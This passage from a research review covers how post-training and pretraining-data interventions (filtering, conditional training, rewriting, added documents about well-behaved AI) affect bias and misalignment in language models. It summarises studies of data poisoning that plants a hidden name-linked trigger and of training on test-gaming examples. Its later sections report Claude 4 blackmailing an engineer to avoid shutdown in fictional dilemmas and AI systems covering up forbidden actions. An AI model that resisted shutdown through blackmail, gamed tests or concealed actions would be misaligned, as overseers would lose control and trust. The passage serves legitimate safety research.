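Tam's and Lin's positions conflict less than they appear to. Tam never says that the base model was neutral. It produced one completion in the voice of the Heritage Foundation and another in the voice of the ACLU, so RLHF was not hiding a single viewpoint. Lin doesn't deny that learned associations can survive RLHF.

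The evidence favours Lin on how post-training works. Yang and colleagues traced DPO's effect to small shifts across the whole network, and Tam's post-trained model used a largely different set of features from its base model. Neither change looks like a separate layer that someone could remove. But the evidence favours Tam on whether older associations persist, at least for toxicity and, less certainly, for partisanship.

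If the mask picture were literally true, removing the refusals should reveal a consistent hidden opinion. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) tested this with questions about Taiwan, using models whose refusals had been removed. In a pilot, one altered model switched to agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, but the full experiment didn't support reading this as a hidden pro-Beijing view. The probability of "yes" had risen from 0.42 to 0.60 on that wording but stayed between 0.03 and 0.09 on two others, and the altered model had become more inclined to say yes to everything. Removing a guardrail introduces changes of its own, so the altered model's answers don't necessarily reveal a bias that was already there.

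It is more accurate to say that post-training changes when a model uses an association. This fits the surviving toxic neurons and the difference between "black" and "DeShawn", and it doesn't assume that the model has a true self behind its answers.

### Whether a model should forget stereotypes

A model needs to know stereotypes to explain why a joke is racist, notice a coded insult or help someone judge whether a job advertisement discriminates, so deleting any associations that survive could remove knowledge it needs. Sun and colleagues warn that training a model to avoid sensitive concepts can weaken its ability to detect bias. In their experiments, making Llama more aware of race reduced its bias, although they tested only a few tasks and some versions became worse at following instructions.

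Deletion can also do wider damage, as it did to the Gemma 3 models in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

The case for deletion is that developers can't foresee every situation in which a stereotype might affect an answer. Guardrails that work on familiar prompts can fail on a dialect or an unusual question format, whereas a model without the association would have nothing to suppress. This argument is strongest for a model with one narrow job, such as scoring loan applications, which doesn't require understanding racist jokes.

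A general assistant can represent the fact that many people think speakers of a dialect are lazy without sharing that prejudice and rating those speakers lower itself. But knowledge of the prejudice and the prejudice itself are both learned from the same text, and a probe that finds a link between the dialect and laziness doesn't show which one the model has learned. Researchers can tell them apart only with paired tests of decisions, like those in the hiring audits. Fuentes and Mueller apply a stricter standard that counts a model as biased if race or gender alters even its internal estimate of someone's competence. That standard could catch a problem before it affects an applicant, but it would also count differences too small to affect anyone. A developer could use it to choose which decisions to test most thoroughly, while keeping the knowledge that lets the model recognise prejudice.

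## Experiments that change the training data instead

Post-training often leaves an association in the weights and changes only when the model uses it. Developers could instead try to keep the model from learning the association by removing, rewriting or adding text during pretraining. Each change to the data usually requires a new training run, so these experiments are expensive. Researchers have run them mainly on toxic language, dangerous knowledge and the behaviour of AI assistants, so the results provide only indirect evidence about social bias.

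### Feedback from the start of training

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested whether feedback works better during pretraining than after it. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. In the main test, a classifier scored every sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the scores.

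Conditional training gave the best results overall. It places a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on the sentence's score, and trains the model on all the text. When the model is in use, the software supplies the "good" marker, and the model writes text like the sentences that followed that marker in training. The model can therefore learn from toxic text without imitating it by default. The model's average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining, and it did about as well on general language tests. Deleting the worst documents also reduced unwanted output, but it made the models less capable in two of the study's three settings, personal information and code style.

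The team imitated the usual order of training by pretraining other models normally on 50% or 90% of the data and using feedback only for the rest. These models were more toxic than the one that had feedback throughout, especially when feedback covered only the last 10%. However, models that got feedback earlier also got more of it, so the experiment doesn't show whether timing or amount mattered more. The team also left out RLHF because its attempts at reinforcement learning with a KL penalty did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

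The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results, so the scores can't reveal the classifier's mistakes, such as a bias against African American English.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The best evidence for deleting text comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A program first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a technical word list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then screened the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document.

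The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing material when they judged each possible answer separately, and they showed no loss on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by post-training methods did.

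The strongest of those methods was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal states when it processes dangerous text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which shows that it had only suppressed the dangerous knowledge. The filtered models still lacked most of that knowledge after the same training, because filtering had kept them from learning it in the first place.

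Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if they had a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and put such information in the prompt. Adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. Further training on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them better at guessing.

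Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered models showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

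This result falls well short of complete ignorance, and the measure is rough. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions of the same public benchmark, so a model can gain points without knowing the subject. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether further training would restore what the filter had removed.

Chen and colleagues' experience with classifiers is more relevant to social bias. They compared several classifiers on artificial documents, using a score that reflects both how much harmful text is caught and how many false alarms are avoided. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, came first with 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used it to recheck what the small model had flagged. The model trained on the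 resulting data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A stereotype classifier would probably have more trouble, since people disagree more about what counts as a stereotype than about what counts as weapons chemistry.

### When deleting harmful text backfires

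Deletion worked less well for harmful behaviour than for dangerous knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that classifiers had rated for harm from 0 to 5. In some versions, they kept only text that scored 0. In others, a language model rewrote riskier pages to explain the harm. For example, a page displaying a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child.

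For the most harmful pages, the team generated conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, then turned the conversations into short educational texts about ethics. It also inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful passages. Software can then steer an answer by repeatedly discarding the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

All the models then went through the same kind of safety fine-tuning and afterwards almost never complied with harmful requests. The researchers trained them further on school mathematics problems and repeated the test to see whether the effect would last.

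| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of riskier text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With texts about ethics as well | 20.0% |
| With warning markers as well | About 8% |

An ordinary test after safety training would have shown almost no difference between these models. The mathematics problems, though unrelated to safety, undid much of the safety training in the model that had learned from ordinary web text. The timing of the markers also mattered. When the team added them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

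Maini and colleagues think the model trained on only the safest text did worst because it had never seen harmful material and hadn't learned how to respond to it. The 5-point difference is modest, but O'Brien and colleagues cite a second study in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without special knowledge. They also tested several of Maini's models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

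By this distinction, social bias is more like toxicity than virology, because a model doesn't need rare facts to rate one applicant lower than another. The distinction is still a hypothesis, since the studies behind it also differ in model size, filters and types of attack.

Rewriting is more promising for bias, because the model still learns that a prejudice exists and can recognise it. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that rewrote the pages could introduce its own assumptions about different groups into 100 billion tokens of new training text. A rewritten page can condemn lynching and still stereotype the people it describes.

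### Text about well-behaved AI

In an experiment on what models learn about AI, adding training text worked better than removing it. Pretraining data contains many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on such text makes it more likely to behave that way when it acts as an AI assistant.

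They used the same size of model as O'Brien and colleagues and compared four versions of the pretraining data. The first was unfiltered. The second left out the 9.3% of the corpus that a word list had flagged as being about AI or hostile non-human minds. The other two kept everything and added artificial documents, amounting to about 1%, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in difficult situations. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or more than two years on a single chip.

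The researchers then gave each base model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that the AI pursued its own goals against its developers' wishes. They had based the artificial documents on one set of scenarios and held out a second set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions the documents covered | Separate questions |
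|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The effect persisted after all four models received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, closely based on Olmo 3's. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added text about well-behaved AI. This doesn't show that pretraining is generally stronger than post-training, because the safety examples in Olmo 3's data mostly concern toxic or dangerous requests, not AI that seeks power. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the unfiltered one after post-training, which fits Maini's finding that some exposure to bad behaviour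 can help later training.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their test, a choice between two written options, is far simpler than real work with tools, and they could do only one training run per condition. The post-training included no reinforcement learning. The models trained on text about well-behaved AI scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven general benchmarks, and the method did not prevent misalignment from later fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data.

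When the team added the text about well-behaved AI only in an extra final stage, about the last 1% of base training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the text was present throughout. Researchers could therefore test many such changes on an existing base model without repeating all of pretraining.

### Why social bias is harder to filter

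A program can find a virology paper or a page of insults in the training data. But most social bias is a pattern across documents that are harmless individually, so a filter that checks each document separately will miss it.

Suppose a model reproduces the proportions in its data, and a filter keeps a share *k*(A) of the texts with continuation A and a share *k*(B) of those with continuation B. The odds after filtering are

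*p*(A) / *p*(B) = *p*₀(A) / *p*₀(B) × *k*(A) / *k*(B).

This has the same form as the odds formula for RLHF, with the filter's decisions in place of the reward. If three-quarters of the stories about nurses have a female nurse, and the filter keeps 99% of both kinds, the odds stay at 3 to 1. If the filter keeps one in 1,000 pages with instructions for making a poison and nearly all pages about cooking, the odds of poison instructions relative to cooking fall about a thousandfold. A filter can also remove all the poison pages, whereas RLHF can never multiply a probability by exactly zero. Korbak's conditional training follows the same rule, with *k* as the share of texts that the classifier marks as good.

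A filter therefore misses the same things as the raters in RLHF. It can also make the problem worse when *k* differs between groups, as it did when Google's word list removed AAE pages from C4 far more often than others. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier findings that filtering can amplify social biases, which is one reason they kept the unwanted text and marked it.

Changing a pattern in the training data requires counting examples across documents, and the counts soon become large. In the corpus behind ELMo, making male and female pronouns equally common alongside stereotypically male occupations would mean deleting 137,000 of the male examples, or 81%, and losing whatever else the model learned from those passages. Adding 137,000 female examples would avoid that loss, but the developer would have to do the same for every group and trait. Equal counts may still not be enough, as Steed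 and colleagues found when they balanced their fine-tuning data.

Dialect is even harder, because no pair of words like "he" and "she" captures it. The developer would need text showing AAE speakers in the full range of jobs and characters, but AAE is rare in web corpora.

The main tests in these experiments on pretraining data measured toxicity, leaks of personal information, dangerous knowledge, compliance with harmful requests and the choices of an imaginary AI assistant. A model could score perfectly on all of them and still judge a speaker of AAE to be lazy. Yahia's comparison of pretraining corpora and Feng's experiment with partisan text came closer to testing for this kind of bias. They establish that changes to the data can affect bias, but not that a developer can rebalance a corpus and get a model that treats people equally when it must infer their group.

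Tice's results suggest that adding text is worth trying first, since adding 1% new documents did more than removing 9% of the old ones. The comparison with bias is imperfect because Tice's added documents taught a consistent lesson about a single character, the AI assistant, while stereotypes concern many groups, each of which a model can infer from many cues. A direct experiment would add documents about speakers of AAE in the last stage of base training, then run matched guise probing on the model before and after post-training. If this reduced bias in the base model, it could also reduce bias in reward models, because Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from the base models they are built on.

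Anthropic has also described an alternative to filtering that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's weights, so that developers can easily remove it after training. This might preserve more useful knowledge than deleting documents does, but it also requires knowing which text contains the unwanted material.

### What a screen can miss

Even a developer who knows what to look for can't rely on reading the training data to catch problems. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

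The effect of a document can also depend on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones, meaning examples chosen to give a model an unwanted trait. In a harmless demonstration, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German, for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

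Clarke and colleagues propose that the model has to learn whether the trait goes with the name or with the number task. The two always occur together in the poisoned lists, and training tends to link the trait to the task, so the model doesn't show the trait in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for numbers. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The effect disappeared when the poisoned lists didn't include the name, and training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce it.

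The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers trained a model on examples of gaming tests, under a prompt that asked it to do whatever would pass. When trained only on these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the data. It did not rise under a normal prompt, so a standard safety test would have missed the change.

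A screen that approves each dataset separately would miss this kind of interaction, and so would a trial run on the suspicious data alone. The experiments used fine-tuning on small models, mostly with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Yahia and colleagues tested corpora that nobody had poisoned and found that a blend could still score as more stereotyped than either of its parts. Ordinary text in standard English may similarly help a model attribute a trait to dialect by providing the contrast, but Clarke's experiments did not test this.

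### How far later training can reach

The case for changing pretraining data is weaker if post-training can alter a model's behaviour in situations unlike the post-training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that it sometimes can. They studied a failure that Anthropic had found in Claude 4. When acting as an agent in fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

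Their explanation resembles the one for covert bias. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the dilemmas required the model to use software tools. Without safety training for that situation, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Dialect may similarly be a cue that ordinary safety examples never connect with fair treatment.

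The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the test, each with an answer in which the model behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with more data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour.

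A dataset less similar to the test generalised better. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the model gives a thoughtful answer based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Three million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did best on the separate audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

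Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The documents looked like pretraining text, but the team added them after pretraining. In one test, this training reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues did something similar at the end of base training, and together the studies suggest that the kind of text may matter more than what the training stage is called. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had reduced alignment failures in its models, but it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

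Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gives a more cautious assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also points to recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His post describes a research team's priorities, not a controlled experiment, but it came seven months after Kutasov's study and covers newer models.

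The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov's study found both outcomes. Training on good answers alone, or on cases like the test, generalised poorly, and training on reasons did better. Lindsey describes what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues searched many datasets for the ones that worked best. Developers can't yet predict which result a new dataset will give.

For social bias, the closest equivalent to training on test-like cases is Kondapally and colleagues' counterfactual fine-tuning on dialect. Its effect did not carry over from separate to side-by-side ratings. The training supplied the right rating without a reason. Kutasov's results suggest adding an explanation of why dialect is not evidence of a person's intelligence or honesty, or training the model to advise an employer who faces that question. This may not work for dialect bias, because blackmail is a deliberate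 act that a model can reason about beforehand, whereas a slightly lower rating may involve no stated reasoning about dialect. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the models' written reasoning similarly left out race and gender.
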